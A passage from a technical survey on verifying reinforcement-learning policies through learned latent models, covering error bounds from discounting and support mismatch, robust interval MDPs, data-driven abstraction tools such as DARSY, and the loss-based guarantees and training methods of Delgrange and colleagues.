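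Discounting acts as a soft horizon because later rewards count for less. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model predicts them correctly, Lobel and Parr's bound on the value error, as a fraction of the highest possible return, is γε / (1 − γ + γε). For ε = 0.001, this is 0.09 at γ = 0.99 and 0.5 at γ = 0.999. For any fixed ε > 0, the bound approaches 1 as γ approaches 1.

### One missing transition

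Without a time limit, the patrol robot satisfies G ¬crash with probability 1 in the latent model and probability 0 in reality. These probabilities would be the same even if the real crash probability were only one in a billion, as long as the model still had 0. *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games* (Chatterjee, 2011) uses essentially this example, with a state that the model never leaves and the real system leaves with probability ε, to show that satisfaction probabilities can jump when transition probabilities barely change.

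The jump occurs because the model has the wrong support. Its working state is an end component, where the robot can stay forever, but in the environment that state has a transition to a crash. A model with a crash probability of 0.5 would be very inaccurate but would still give the correct probability of satisfying G ¬crash, which is 0. The opposite mistake is also possible. A neural network with a softmax output layer gives every outcome a positive probability, so it would predict an eventual crash even for a robot that cannot crash.

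The delivery task has no time limit either, but it is much less sensitive to model error. The robot succeeds with probability g / (g + c), where g and c are the probabilities of reaching the goal and of crashing in one step. With the true values, this is 0.01 / 0.011 ≈ 0.909. A model that puts the crash probability at 0.002 instead of 0.001 gives 0.01 / 0.012 ≈ 0.833. Even the latent model that rules out crashes predicts certain success and so is off by only 0.091.

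A delivery, by contrast, soon ends in success or failure. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) presents a bound for such tasks, which goes back to work by Haesaert and co-authors. The error is at most ε times the expected number of steps until the robot either reaches the goal or enters a state from which it can no longer reach it. In the environment this takes 1 / 0.011 ≈ 91 steps on average, so the bound is 0.091, which is exactly the error of the latent model without crashes. The expected number of steps in the model also gives a valid bound, and a model checker can compute it. Here it is 100 steps, so the bound is 0.1.

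The theorem requires that the same states can reach the target in the model as in the environment. In the patrol task, the target is the crash, which the working state can reach in the environment but not in the model, so the theorem does not apply. Spork and colleagues give an example in which three states match one another to within ε per step, for any positive ε, but reach a goal with probabilities 0, ½ and 1.

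### When the support is right

If the model has exactly the right set of possible transitions, no jump can occur. Chatterjee calls two such models structurally equivalent and proves a bound for them that covers MDPs and also games in which two players choose moves at the same time. Let d be the largest difference between the two models in any single transition probability, η the smallest positive transition probability, and |S| the number of states. Then the best achievable satisfaction probabilities differ by at most

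(1 + d/η)^(2|S|) − 1.

The result is for parity conditions, which can express any LTL formula if |S| counts the states of the product with the formula's automaton. There is no horizon and no discount factor in the formula, and for a fixed |S| and η it goes to zero with d. (Chatterjee takes η from one of the two models. It is safer to take the smaller of the two minima, because the proof needs a limit on the ratio of corresponding probabilities, and that ratio can exceed 1 + d/η if the other model contains a smaller probability.)

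The proof uses a classical result by Freidlin and Wentzell about Markov chains. The probability of leaving a set of states through a particular exit is a ratio of two polynomials in the transition probabilities, each with no negative coefficients and a degree of at most |S|. A simple example is g / (g + c). If no transition probability changes by more than a factor of 1 + r, each polynomial changes by at most a factor of (1 + r)^|S|, and the ratio by at most (1 + r)^(2|S|). Chatterjee applies this to discounted objectives and gets a bound that does not depend on the discount factors, so it still holds in the limit as they go to 1, where the discounted objectives become the parity condition. The argument fails if one model lacks a transition that the other has, because the ratio of 0.001 to 0 is infinite.

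The formula gives a very weak numerical guarantee. For the three-state delivery task with crash probabilities of 0.001 and 0.002, it gives a bound of 2⁶ − 1 = 63, although the true difference is 0.076. To bring the bound down to 0.01, every probability in the model would have to be accurate to within about 0.0000017, or about five billionths if there were 1,000 states.

Some of this weakness is unavoidable. Chatterjee describes a random walk on a line of 2n + 1 states that stops when it reaches either end. A walk from the middle stops at the left end with probability ½ if each step is equally likely to go left or right, and with probability about ½ + nε if each step goes left with probability ½ + ε. For n = 100 and ε = 0.001, a bias too small to notice in a few thousand steps raises this probability from 0.5 to about 0.6. The error can therefore grow in proportion to the number of states,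 and for small errors the formula overestimates it only by a constant factor on this example.

Chatterjee argues that it is often realistic to know the support, because a system's designer usually knows which variables can change at each step and lacks only the probabilities. That is plausible for a communication protocol, but for a latent model learned from experience, the designer would have to know which transitions between learned states are possible, and nobody has written these down.

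### Planning for the worst model that fits the data

An error bound on a single model treats all errors alike, whether or not they affect the probability of satisfying the specification. One can instead use a set of models that contains the real environment with high confidence, and choose the policy whose lowest satisfaction probability across the set is highest. If the set contains the real environment, the policy satisfies the specification there with at least that probability.

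The formal object is a robust MDP. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe it as a game in which the agent chooses an action and an adversary, usually called nature, then chooses the transition probabilities from a given set. In an interval MDP, the most common kind, this set consists of a lower and an upper limit for each transition probability. For ¬crash U goal, the value iteration from the first section needs one change:

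v(s) = max over a of min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′) v(s′),

where 𝒫(s, a) is the set of distributions allowed by the intervals. The minimum is easy to compute. First give every next state its lower limit, then hand out the remaining probability, starting with the worst next state and filling each up to its upper limit until nothing is left.

This works because the adversary may choose the probabilities separately for each state and action, a property called rectangularity. Without it, even evaluating a given policy is NP-hard in general. But rectangularity makes the result more pessimistic. If one unknown quantity, such as how slippery the floor is, determines the probabilities in many states, the set contains combinations of probabilities that no real floor could produce.

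The intervals are usually computed from counts of observed transitions. Suppose the robot has taken 1,000 steps from its working state, reached the goal 10 times and never crashed, which is plausible even if the true crash probability is 0.001. The Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to compute confidence intervals for a probability, gives an interval of 0 to 0.0076 for crashing and 0.0027 to 0.025 for reaching the goal, each with 99.9% confidence. In the worst case within these intervals, the delivery succeeds with probability 0.0027 / (0.0027 + 0.0076) ≈ 0.26, and the robot patrols for 100 steps without a crash with probability 0.47. The true values are 0.91 and 0.90, so these lower bounds are correct but loose. A single model fitted to the same data would put both probabilities at 1. After 100,000 steps with 100 crashes and 1,000 deliveries, both lower bounds would be about 0.87.

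The guarantee holds only if all intervals are correct at once. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) describes the usual solution, which is to divide the permitted failure probability δ equally among all possible transitions. For a transition that never occurred in n tries, the upper limit on its probability is about ln(2/δ′)/n, where δ′ is one interval's share of δ, so having a million times as many intervals makes the limit only a few times larger.

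For the patrol task without a time limit, the worst-case probability of satisfaction is always 0, because a Clopper–Pearson interval always includes a positive crash probability. The common workaround, according to *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is again to assume a smallest transition probability. Many definitions of interval MDPs avoid the issue by requiring every interval to be either exactly zero or entirely above zero, so that all models in the set have the same support. Robust value iteration can also handle intervals that include zero if the formula is reach-avoid. This is harder when satisfaction depends on end components, because such intervals let the adversary decide which end components exist.

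### Intervals for continuous systems

A pendulum's state is an angle and a velocity, so it has infinitely many possible states. The common approach is to divide the state space into small boxes and treat each box as one state of an interval MDP. The probability of moving from one box to another depends on where in the first box the pendulum starts, so the interval for that probability has to cover this variation as well as the sampling error.

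*Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) does this with very little knowledge of the system. The method needs a Lipschitz constant L such that two states at distance r, under the same action and random disturbance, lead to next states at most L · r apart.

1. Choose boxes such that all states in a box have the same labels. Everything outside the region covered by boxes becomes a single state that counts as failure.
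2. For each box and action, sample a number of transitions. Around each observed next state, draw a ball that is large enough to contain the next state from any other starting point in the box under the same disturbance.
3. For each target box, count the balls that lie entirely inside it and the balls that touch it. The first count gives the lower limit of the interval and the second gives the upper limit, both by the Clopper–Pearson method.
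4. Combine the interval MDP with the formula's automaton and run robust value iteration. The result is a policy and a lower bound on its satisfaction probability.

The method assumes a Lipschitz constant and also that disturbances at different steps are independent and have the same distribution. A gust of wind that lasts for several steps violates the independence assumption. Data alone cannot confirm the Lipschitz constant, since the system may change abruptly between two samples.

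Other researchers first fit a statistical model of the dynamics and then derive the intervals from it. Gaussian-process regression, for example, predicts a mean and a variance for the next state, and the variance is large where data are scarce. A kernel function determines how much an observation at one state affects the prediction at another. In high dimensions, the method needs more data than it can process, because common kernels relate only nearby states and computation time grows with the cube of the number of samples.

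Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *Promises of Deep Kernel Learning for Control Synthesis*, therefore pass each state through a neural network before applying the kernel. For every box, they bound the network's output by linear functions and use these functions to bound the predicted mean and variance. From the bounds on the mean and variance, they compute the smallest and largest probability of moving from that box to each of the others. They apply this method to systems with up to five dimensions and networks with up to three hidden layers.

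Their guarantee assumes that the noise is Gaussian and that the unknown dynamics are a random sample from the Gaussian process. The second assumption is hard to justify when training has shaped the kernel. Reed and colleagues warn that a poorly trained network may underestimate the uncertainty. The intervals could then miss the true probabilities, and the later calculation would not reveal the error. *Formal Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression* (2022) replaces the random-sample assumption with the requirement that the dynamics belong to a space of smooth functions that the kernel defines (a reproducing kernel Hilbert space). It also allows any sub-Gaussian noise, meaning noise with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Data-Driven Control via Conditional Mean Embeddings*, use another kernel method to learn the distribution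 of the next state directly, and build sets of models that cover both the learning error and the error from dividing the space into boxes.

### Certified and simulated success

*DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026) turns the method based on Lipschitz constants into a software tool and tests it on 13 benchmarks. The tool handles safety with a time limit and formulas that a finite stretch of behaviour can satisfy, such as reach-avoid specifications. The following lower bounds hold with 99.9% confidence, and the column headings give the number of sampled transitions per box and action.

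| Task | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass pushed along a line (double integrator) | 0.917 | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| Simple vehicle with obstacles (Dubins, two dimensions) | 0.474 | 0.937 | 0.993 |
| Car that has to climb a hill (MountainCar) | 0.055 | 0.770 | 0.974 |
| Pendulum with Gaussian noise | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.622 |

With 100,000 samples, the policy for each of these tasks succeeded in all 1,000 simulated runs. The policy for the hill-climbing car already did so with 1,000 samples, even though the certified bound was then only 0.055.

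The finite-horizon argument explains most of this gap. The car's interval MDP has about 32 million transitions, and the probability that any of their intervals is wrong may be at most 0.001 in total. With 1,000 samples, the upper bound on the probability of failure is therefore about 0.025 per step, even if no sample led to failure, and the adversary can choose that value at every step. Over 100 steps, this leaves a success probability of 0.08. The same calculation gives 0.78 for 10,000 samples and 0.975 for 100,000, close to the certified values. Badings and colleagues also say the main difficulty of this task is its large number of steps.

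For the pendulum, Gaussian noise spreads the next state over many boxes. The probability of landing in each box has its own upper limit, and the limits for the bad boxes can add up to far more than the probability of landing in one of them. A variant of the tool also computes intervals for blocks of neighbouring boxes, which caps this sum. With 100,000 samples, the variant raises the pendulum's bound from 0.622 to 0.743, but it makes little difference on most other benchmarks.

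These bounds take a lot of data. The car has only two state variables, but the tool divides its state space into 250,500 boxes with three actions each, so taking 100,000 samples for each box and action requires 75 billion transitions. A fast simulator that can start from any state produces them in about 17 minutes on a laptop, but a physical robot could not. The number of boxes also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The benchmark with the most variables, a temperature-control task with four, uses 12 divisions per variable and 20,736 boxes. At the same resolution, a robot arm with a dozen joint angles and velocities would need about nine trillion boxes.

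## How does a guarantee carry over from a learned latent model to the real environment?

The interval methods need samples from every box of the state space. But under any one policy the agent visits only a small fraction of the boxes, and errors elsewhere do not matter for checking that policy. In *DeepMDP*, Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019) proved that if a latent model's average error over the states a policy visits is small, the model also predicts the policy's future rewards well on average over those states. In their work on distillation, Delgrange and colleagues extended this theorem from rewards to formal specifications.

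### When an encoder may merge two states

Bisimulation defines precisely when merged states behave alike. It sorts states into groups such that any two states in a group have the same labels and, whichever action the agent takes, the same probability of leading into each group. If rewards matter, they must match too. Gelada and colleagues give the example of the video game Asteroids, where the asteroids' colours vary at random without affecting play. Two screens that differ only in these colours are bisimilar, so an encoder can map both to one latent state without losing anything relevant.

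This definition is all or nothing. Two states with crash probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0011 are not bisimilar, any more than a working robot and a wreck are. The bisimulation distance measures the difference by degrees. Fix a policy and a discount factor γ. Two states s and t have distance 1 if their labels differ, and otherwise

d(s, t) = γ · W(P(· | s), P(· | t)),

where P(· | s) is the distribution over next states under the policy. W is the Wasserstein distance, the lowest average cost of turning one distribution into the other if moving probability from state x to state y costs d(x, y). The distance d appears on both sides of the equation, but because γ is below 1 there is exactly one solution. If two deterministic runs first show different labels after k steps, their starting states are at distance γ^k. States at distance 0 are bisimilar under the policy.

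To compare a latent model with the environment, put the states of both into one large set and measure the distance between each real state s and its latent state φ(s). Take the patrol robot, whose latent model rules out crashes. From the working state, the real robot crashes with probability 0.001, and its labels then differ from the model's. Otherwise, both are in their working states again. With γ = 0.99, the distance therefore satisfies

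d = 0.99 × (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × d),

which gives d ≈ 0.090.

The bisimulation distance also bounds how much the discounted probability of reaching a label can differ between the latent model and the real environment. The discounted probability counts reaching the label after k steps as γ^k instead of 1. It equals the ordinary probability of reaching the label before the run ends, if the run ends with probability 1 − γ at each step. At γ = 0.99, the run lasts 100 steps on average, and the robot crashes before it ends with probability 0.090. In the latent model, this probability is 0, so the gap is 0.090, which in this example is exactly the bisimulation distance.

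The distance is intractable to compute in a continuous environment, and computing it would also require the transition function, which is unknown. However, a much simpler quantity bounds it on average.

### Two losses

Gelada and colleagues measure a latent model by how well it predicts one step. The reward loss at a state s and action a is |R(s, a) − R̄(φ(s), a)|, the difference between the real and predicted rewards. The transition loss is the distance between two distributions over the next latent state. The first, φP(· | s, a), comes from taking action a in the environment from s and encoding the resulting state with φ. The second, P̄(· | φ(s), a), is the latent model's prediction.

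If both losses are small in every state, so is the model's error. But nobody can measure the maximum loss over states that the agent has never seen. Gelada and colleagues give the example of Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which an agent rarely gets far enough to collect data from most of the state space. They therefore prove a second version of the result, which uses the average losses over the states a given policy visits and the actions it takes.

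Their latent states are vectors of real numbers, and they compare predictions using the Wasserstein distance. This requires the latent model to be smooth, so that nearby latent states lead to nearby next states, a condition they call relatively strong. Delgrange and colleagues use finitely many latent states and set the distance between any two different ones to 1. The Wasserstein distance then becomes the total variation distance, and the smoothness condition holds automatically.

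### The bound and its proof

Let the latent policy π̄ run in the environment, and let ξ(s) be the long-run share of steps that it spends in state s. The transition loss L is the average total variation distance between φP(· | s, a) and P̄(· | φ(s), a), with s drawn from ξ and a from π̄. Let V(s) be the discounted probability, starting from s, of reaching a goal without a crash on the way, and V̄ the same quantity in the latent model. The theorem is

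average over ξ of |V(s) − V̄(φ(s))| ≤ γL / (1 − γ).

It covers ¬crash U goal and F goal. It also covers G ¬crash, because a gap in the discounted probability of F crash is a gap for its opposite too. The proof is short:

1. If s is a goal or crash state, the gap is zero. Its latent state has the same labels, so both values are 1 or both are 0.
2. In any other state, V(s) is γ times the average of V(s′) over the real next states s′, and V̄(φ(s)) is γ times the average of V̄ over the next latent states that the model predicts.
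3. Now compare both with a mixed quantity, the average of V̄(φ(s′)), which takes the next state from the environment and its value from the model. The gap at s is at most γ times the sum of two errors: the average gap at the next state, and the error from predicting the wrong distribution of next latent states.
4. The second error is at most the total variation distance at s, because V̄ lies between 0 and 1. Averaged over ξ, it is at most L.
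5. If s follows the long-run frequencies ξ, so does the next state s′. Averaged over ξ, the first error is therefore at most the average gap D itself.

Together these steps give D ≤ γ(D + L), and solving for D gives the theorem. Step 5 is why the average uses long-run frequencies. If the average were taken any other way, the average gap could be larger at the next step than at the current one, and the proof would fail.

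For rewards, the bound is (L_R + γKL) / (1 − γ), where L_R is the average reward loss and K limits how much the values of any two latent states can differ. The average label-based bisimulation distance is also at most γL / (1 − γ).

In the patrol task, the model's prediction is wrong by 0.001 in the working state and correct in the crash state. If restarting takes one step, the robot spends one step in 1,001 in the crash state, so L ≈ 0.000999 and the bound is 99 × 0.000999 ≈ 0.099. The true gap is 0.090. Someone who knew only the model's answer and L could conclude that the discounted crash probability is at most 0.099, on average over the states the robot visits.

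Raising γ brings the discounted probability closer to the satisfaction probability, but the bound grows faster than the actual gap between the model and the real environment. At γ = 0.999 the gap is 0.50 and the bound is 1.00, and at γ = 0.9999 they are 0.91 and 10. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the bound is informative only if L is below (1 − γ)/γ. The model must therefore misplace less than about 1% of the probability per step at γ = 0.99, and less than about 0.1% at γ = 0.999.

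One way to handle a low discount factor is to verify only short tasks. In *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024) divide a large environment into rooms and train latent policies to leave each room through a particular door without hitting anything. A planner then uses the success probabilities from the latent models to choose a door in each room. Discounting distorts the success probability much less for crossing one room than for crossing the whole environment, but the planner still has to account for the error in every room along the route.

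### What the theorem assumes

The result depends on five conditions:

- The environment is ergodic. Under any policy, the agent keeps returning to one set of states, and the probability of finding it in each of them settles to a fixed value.
- Rewards are bounded. This matters only for the reward version, since discounted probabilities always lie between 0 and 1.
- The encoder preserves labels, so a crash state never shares a latent state with a safe one. Without this, step 1 of the proof fails.
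- The latent model has finitely many states. A model checker needs this as well.
- The loss comes from data that the verified policy itself produced.

Because of the last condition, the guarantee covers only the latent policy that Delgrange and colleagues train to imitate the designer's original neural network, not the original network itself. It applies when the latent policy runs in the environment through the encoder.

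Delgrange and colleagues point out that every process with repeated episodes is ergodic. But suppose the patrol robot does not restart and stays a wreck after its first crash. In the long run it spends all its time as a wreck, a state that the latent model predicts perfectly, so the transition loss and the average gap are both 0. The theorem still holds for this long-run average, but it is worthless because the average gives no weight to the working state.

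Restarts solve this problem but change what the undiscounted specification means. Any robot that can crash then satisfies G ¬crash with probability 0, whether it crashes once a minute or once a century, and only the discounted probability differs between the two cases. The meaning of F goal also changes if an episode can end before the robot reaches the goal, because a later episode may succeed. To specify success within a single episode, the designer can label the episode's end and use the formula ¬end U goal. The probability of ¬crash U goal keeps its meaning without discounting, because the outcome depends only on whether the robot first crashes or reaches the goal.

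### Estimating the loss

The transition loss compares two distributions for each state, but an agent in a continuous environment almost never returns to exactly the same state, so it sees only one next state for each state it visits. To estimate φP(· | s, a), it would need a simulator that can take action a from s repeatedly, for many states s. Gelada and colleagues avoid the problem in their experiments by assuming the environment is deterministic, so that one sample determines the whole distribution.

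Delgrange and colleagues want to cover random environments, so they estimate a larger quantity. At each step, they look up the probability that the latent model gave to the latent state that actually came next, and subtract it from 1. The average over T steps is

L̂ = (1/T) Σ [1 − P̄(φ(s′) | φ(s), a)].

Each term is the total variation distance between the model's prediction and a distribution that puts all its probability on the observed next state. The average of these distances is at least as large as the distance computed after averaging the observations. L̂ therefore converges to a value, called the measurable loss, that is at least L. The bound remains valid if the measurable loss replaces L.

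The number of steps comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent quantities between 0 and 1 can stray from its expected value. According to Delgrange and colleagues,

T ≥ ln(4/δ) / (2ε²)

steps are enough to estimate both the reward loss and the measurable transition loss to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, this is about 2.2 million steps.

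The bound multiplies the loss by γ/(1 − γ) = 99, so an error of 0.001 in the loss adds an error of 0.099 to the bound. For the crash-free patrol model, the measured loss would be about 0.001 and the certified bound about 0.198, twice the bound from the exact loss. The agent would need about 215 million steps to reduce the contribution of sampling error to 0.01.

Hoeffding's inequality requires more data than necessary here because it allows for losses that vary constantly between 0 and 1, while this model's loss is 1 at a crash and 0 at every other step. The Clopper–Pearson method also applies, since the loss takes only two values. If the robot crashes ten times in 10,000 steps, Clopper–Pearson gives an upper limit of 0.0018 on the expected loss with 97.5% confidence. That is within 0.001 of the estimate, with less than a hundredth of the data Hoeffding's inequality would need.

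The designer also has to finish training the model before the agent collects this data. Suppose a designer trains the patrol model on 300 steps without a crash and measures its loss on the same 300 steps. The measured loss is 0 because those steps contain no crashes, which is also why the model is wrong. Fresh data would reveal the error, since the robot crashes about 2,200 times in 2.2 million steps.

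### Are the steps of one run independent?

Hoeffding's inequality requires independent samples, but each step of a run begins where the last one ended, so consecutive steps are dependent. Delgrange and colleagues argue that in an ergodic environment the samples can be treated as independent draws from ξ "in the limit". Ergodicity ensures that the average loss converges to the right value over an infinitely long run, but it is not enough to prove the lemma's accuracy guarantee after a specific number of steps.

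Consider a robot that works in one of two halls and moves to the other with probability 10⁻⁷ per step. The environment is ergodic, and in the long run the robot spends half its time in each hall. Suppose the latent model predicts the first hall almost perfectly and is completely wrong about the second, so its true loss is about 0.5. A robot that starts in the first hall has about an 80% chance of staying there for 2.2 million steps, in which case the loss measured over those steps is close to 0 and the error is about 0.5. The lemma allows an error above 0.001 with a probability of at most 5%, so it is false for this environment.

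The agent's 2.2 million samples carry far less information than the same number of independent ones. In this example, the variance of the average is about 1/p times as large as for independent samples, where p is the probability of changing halls. With p = 10⁻⁷, the whole run carries less information than one independent sample. In the patrol task, by contrast, the robot resumes work one step after every crash, so treating its steps as independent makes almost no difference.

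Versions of Hoeffding's inequality exist for Markov chains, but they need an upper bound on how long the chain takes to become nearly independent of its starting state. The agent cannot get this bound from its own data, as with the rare transition in the F h example, so someone has to supply a fact about the environment.

If the environment resets after exactly H steps and draws each initial state independently from the same distribution, then whole episodes are independent even though the steps within them are not. The average loss within an episode lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to these averages without any assumption about mixing. But each of the 2.2 million samples must now be an episode, so with 100-step episodes the agent needs 220 million steps.

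### A perfect model with a positive loss

The measurable loss has a floor. Suppose the latent model gives the patrol robot the correct crash probability of 0.001. Its true transition loss is 0. But at an ordinary step the model gave only 0.999 to what happened, which adds 0.001 to the sum, and at a crash it gave only 0.001, which adds 0.999. In the working state, the expected loss is

1 − (0.999² + 0.001²) ≈ 0.002.

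The bound is therefore about 0.198, even though the model is perfect. The table below shows three latent models of the same robot at γ = 0.99, without sampling error.

| Crash probability in the model | True gap | Bound from the true loss | Bound from the measurable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.090 | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| 0.0005 | 0.043 | 0.049 | 0.148 |
| 0.001 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 0.198 |

A model with accurate probabilities can get a worse certificate than one that leaves out rare events. The measurable loss is lowest for a model that puts all its probability on the most likely next state, so for a robot that rarely crashes, training to minimise this loss would produce a model that leaves out crashes. Delgrange and colleagues train with a different loss, based on the logarithm of the predicted probabilities, which favours correct probabilities. However, they then use the measured losses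 to choose among trained models, and this can again favour models with too little randomness.

The minimum loss is higher in the delivery task because more can happen at each step. If the robot restarts one step after each crash or delivery, even a perfect model has a measurable loss of about 0.0215. At γ = 0.99 this gives a bound of 2.1, which is too large to guarantee anything.

The floor cannot be calculated from the model alone and then subtracted from the loss. Suppose the model predicts two next latent states with probability ½ each. Its measurable loss is ½ whichever of the two occurs. If the next state is truly random, with equal odds, the model is perfect. But the next state may instead depend on some detail of the real state that the encoder discards, such as which way the robot is facing. The model is then off by ½ in every state, and its predictions may be useless for the specification.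 The sequence of latent states can be identical in both cases. To tell them apart, the designer needs repeated samples from the same real state, or an assumption about how the next state depends on the details that the encoder discards.

The true loss, unlike the measurable one, is not sensitive to randomness in the latent model that also exists in the environment. Randomness that arises because the encoder has merged states increases both losses, so Delgrange and colleagues' claim that the true loss is not sensitive to randomness in the latent model does not hold in general. In a deterministic environment, the two losses are equal.

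Even harmless merging of states can then make the bound useless. Suppose a robot crosses a corridor of ten cells at one cell per step, with the goal at the end, and the encoder maps all ten cells to one latent state. The latent model can do no better than leave this state with a probability of about 0.1 per step. If it uses 0.1, it is wrong by 0.1 in nine of the cells and by 0.9 in the last one. If the robot restarts after each arrival at the goal, the true loss is about 0.16, and the bound at γ = 0.99 is about 16. The actual average gap in the discounted probability of reaching the goal is only 0.036. The model gets each step somewhat wrong because the latent state doesn't distinguish the robot's positions in the corridor, but these errors largely cancel over the crossing. The theorem cannot account for this cancellation, since it treats any misplaced probability as if it could make the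 difference between success and failure.

### From the average state to the initial state

A specification is about runs from the initial state, but the theorem is about the average state. If the agent spends a share ξ(s) of its steps in state s, then the gap at s contributes ξ(s) times its size to the average. So

|V(s) − V̄(φ(s))| ≤ γL / ((1 − γ) ξ(s)).

Delgrange and colleagues use the same step to compare two real states that share a latent state. The values of the two states differ by at most γL/(1 − γ) times the sum of their 1/ξ terms. The designer can use this bound to check whether the encoder was right to merge them, but only if the agent visits both often, because a state where it spends one step in a thousand adds at most 0.001 to the loss, even if the model is completely wrong there.

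In the patrol example, dividing by ξ barely changes the bound, because the robot spends 99.9% of its steps in a single working state. In a real building, "working" covers thousands of positions. If the robot returns to its starting position only after a crash, it is there once in 1,001 steps, and the bound for that position is 99 instead of 0.099, although the true gap is still 0.090.

In a continuous environment, the bound is usually undefined because it divides by the probability that the robot is at one exact position with one exact velocity, which is typically zero. Delgrange and colleagues raise this objection in *Deep SPI* and prove two replacements, both for rewards.

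Their first replacement applies to the initial state and multiplies the error by the average episode length. If every episode starts in the same state, the agent is there once per episode, so 1/ξ is the average episode length, even if all other states have probability zero. The argument also works for random initial states if we bound only the average gap over them. For specifications, the bound becomes the average episode length times γL/(1 − γ). With episodes of 200 steps and γ = 0.99, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 at the start requires a transition loss of about five millionths. Measuring the loss to that precision with Hoeffding's inequality would take nearly 90 billion steps, even if the steps were independent.

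The second replacement does not require the bound to hold for every state. If the average gap is small, only a small share of the visited states can have a large gap. With an average of at most 0.099, the robot spends at most a fifth of its time in states where the model is off by more than 0.5. To guarantee that the model is off by more than 0.1 in at most 1% of the visited states, the average gap has to be at most 0.001, and the transition loss about 0.00001. This kind of guarantee makes sense in continuous spaces, and it may be enough if the model only has to be right most of the time. For a safety specification, even a small share of exceptions matters, because a competent robot spends very few of its steps in states from which it is about to crash.

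## How are verifiable latent models trained, and how tight are their guarantees?

A useful guarantee requires a latent model that predicts the next latent state well and a latent policy that performs about as well as the original network. These aims conflict because merging almost all states makes the next latent state easy to predict but leaves the policy unable to tell situations apart. Delgrange and co-authors have published three training methods that deal with this conflict and have measured the resulting losses on standard benchmarks.

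### Distilling a finished policy

In their work on distillation, Delgrange and colleagues start with a policy already trained with an ordinary deep reinforcement learning algorithm. They then train a variational autoencoder, in which one neural network compresses data into a short code and another reconstructs the data from it.

1. The original policy runs in the environment, and a buffer stores each transition: the state, the action, the reward and the next state.
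2. The encoder turns the state and the next state into strings of bits, which are the latent states.
3. Decoder networks reconstruct the real state and the reward from these codes, and the latent policy predicts which action the original policy took.
4. The latent transition function predicts the code of the next state.
5. Gradient descent adjusts all the networks to reduce the sum of two terms. The distortion measures the errors in step 3, and the rate measures how far the prediction in step 4 was from the encoder's output.

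The easiest way to reduce the rate is to ignore the input and give every state the same code, since the next code is then always predictable. This failure is called posterior collapse. The bits reserved for labels keep a crash state apart from a safe one, but they don't separate two safe states. In one test on CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole, the encoder ended up using only two latent states. A collapsed model can have a low transition loss because it is wrong only about when the labels change. But its latent policy has to treat nearly all situations alike, so a low loss is weak evidence of a useful model unless the policy has also been tested.

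Delgrange and colleagues use several countermeasures against encoder collapse. They give the rate a weight of 0 at first and raise it slowly to 1. They add a bonus for spreading the states over many codes, whose weight starts at 10 and fades out after the first 10,000 training steps. They also replay transitions from rarely used latent states more often. Without the changing weights, the encoder collapsed almost immediately, so a designer has to tune several schedules before the actual distillation begins.

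The rate is also only a substitute for the transition loss in the bound. If the encoder is deterministic and the model gives probability p to the latent state that comes next, that step adds −log p to the rate and 1 − p to the measurable loss. Since −log p is never smaller than 1 − p, a low rate implies a low measurable loss, but the guarantee concerns a different policy and encoder. The training data come from the original policy, whereas the guarantee is about the latent one. The encoder is also random during training, while for verification the designer makes it always choose its most likely output. The trained transition function may no longer fit the resulting encoder, and Delgrange and colleagues later re-estimated it by counting transitions in new data, which gave lower losses.

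### Putting the transition loss into the objective

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, also distil a finished policy, but they train directly on the quantities in the bound. They compare the transitions that the original policy produces in the environment with those that the decoder reconstructs when the latent policy runs in the latent model. The measure of difference is the Wasserstein distance. From it they derive the objective

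reconstruction error + reward loss + β · (steady-state regulariser + transition loss),

where the designer chooses the weight β.

The transition loss makes the latent model's one-step predictions accurate along the original policy's path. Verification also requires a latent policy that chooses actions using only latent states, because the original policy depends on real states, which are unavailable to a model checker.

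The steady-state regulariser trains the latent policy to behave like the original policy by comparing two collections of latent transitions. In the first, the original policy acts in the environment, the encoder maps each state and action to a latent state and action, and the latent model generates the next latent state. In the second, the latent policy runs entirely in the latent model. If the two collections have the same distribution, the latent policy visits the same latent states as the original policy and takes the corresponding actions there.

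Delgrange and colleagues estimate the two Wasserstein distances by training two more networks, called critics. Each critic assigns a number to every transition and is trained to maximize the difference between its average on one collection of transitions and its average on the other. A penalty limits how steeply the critic's output can change with its input. The largest difference that any function can achieve under this limit equals the Wasserstein distance, so the encoder, latent model and latent policy are trained to minimize the difference. An imperfect critic finds too small a difference, so the training objective can underestimate the transition loss, and the designer still has to measure that loss afterwards on new runs of the latent policy.

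This method avoids posterior collapse without special schedules or replay rules, and distils policies up to ten times faster than the variational autoencoder. The latent policies recover the original policies' returns and occasionally exceed them. However, Delgrange and colleagues found it laborious to distil policies that are very sensitive to noise, such as those for simulated robots.

### Latent states made of bits

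An encoder with n bits can distinguish 2ⁿ latent states, so 14 outputs are enough for 16,384 states. The network computes a number for each bit that is not reserved for a label, and the bit is 1 if the number is positive. Gradient descent cannot work with such a sudden jump, so a steep S-shaped curve replaces it during training. The designer switches back to exact zeros and ones for model checking and for running the policy.

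The latent transition function has to predict the next string of bits. The simplest approach, which the variational autoencoder used, predicts a separate probability for each bit and treats the bits as independent. Delgrange and colleagues show with a small example how badly this can go. The first bit means "goal", the second means "unsafe", and the third tells two unsafe states apart. From the start, the system moves to the goal with probability 1/2 and to each unsafe state with probability 1/4. The three bits are therefore 1 with probabilities 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4. Multiplying these as if the bits were independent gives the following predictions:

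| Next latent state | Code | True probability | Prediction with independent bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 000 | 0 | 3/16 |
| goal | 100 | 1/2 | 3/16 |
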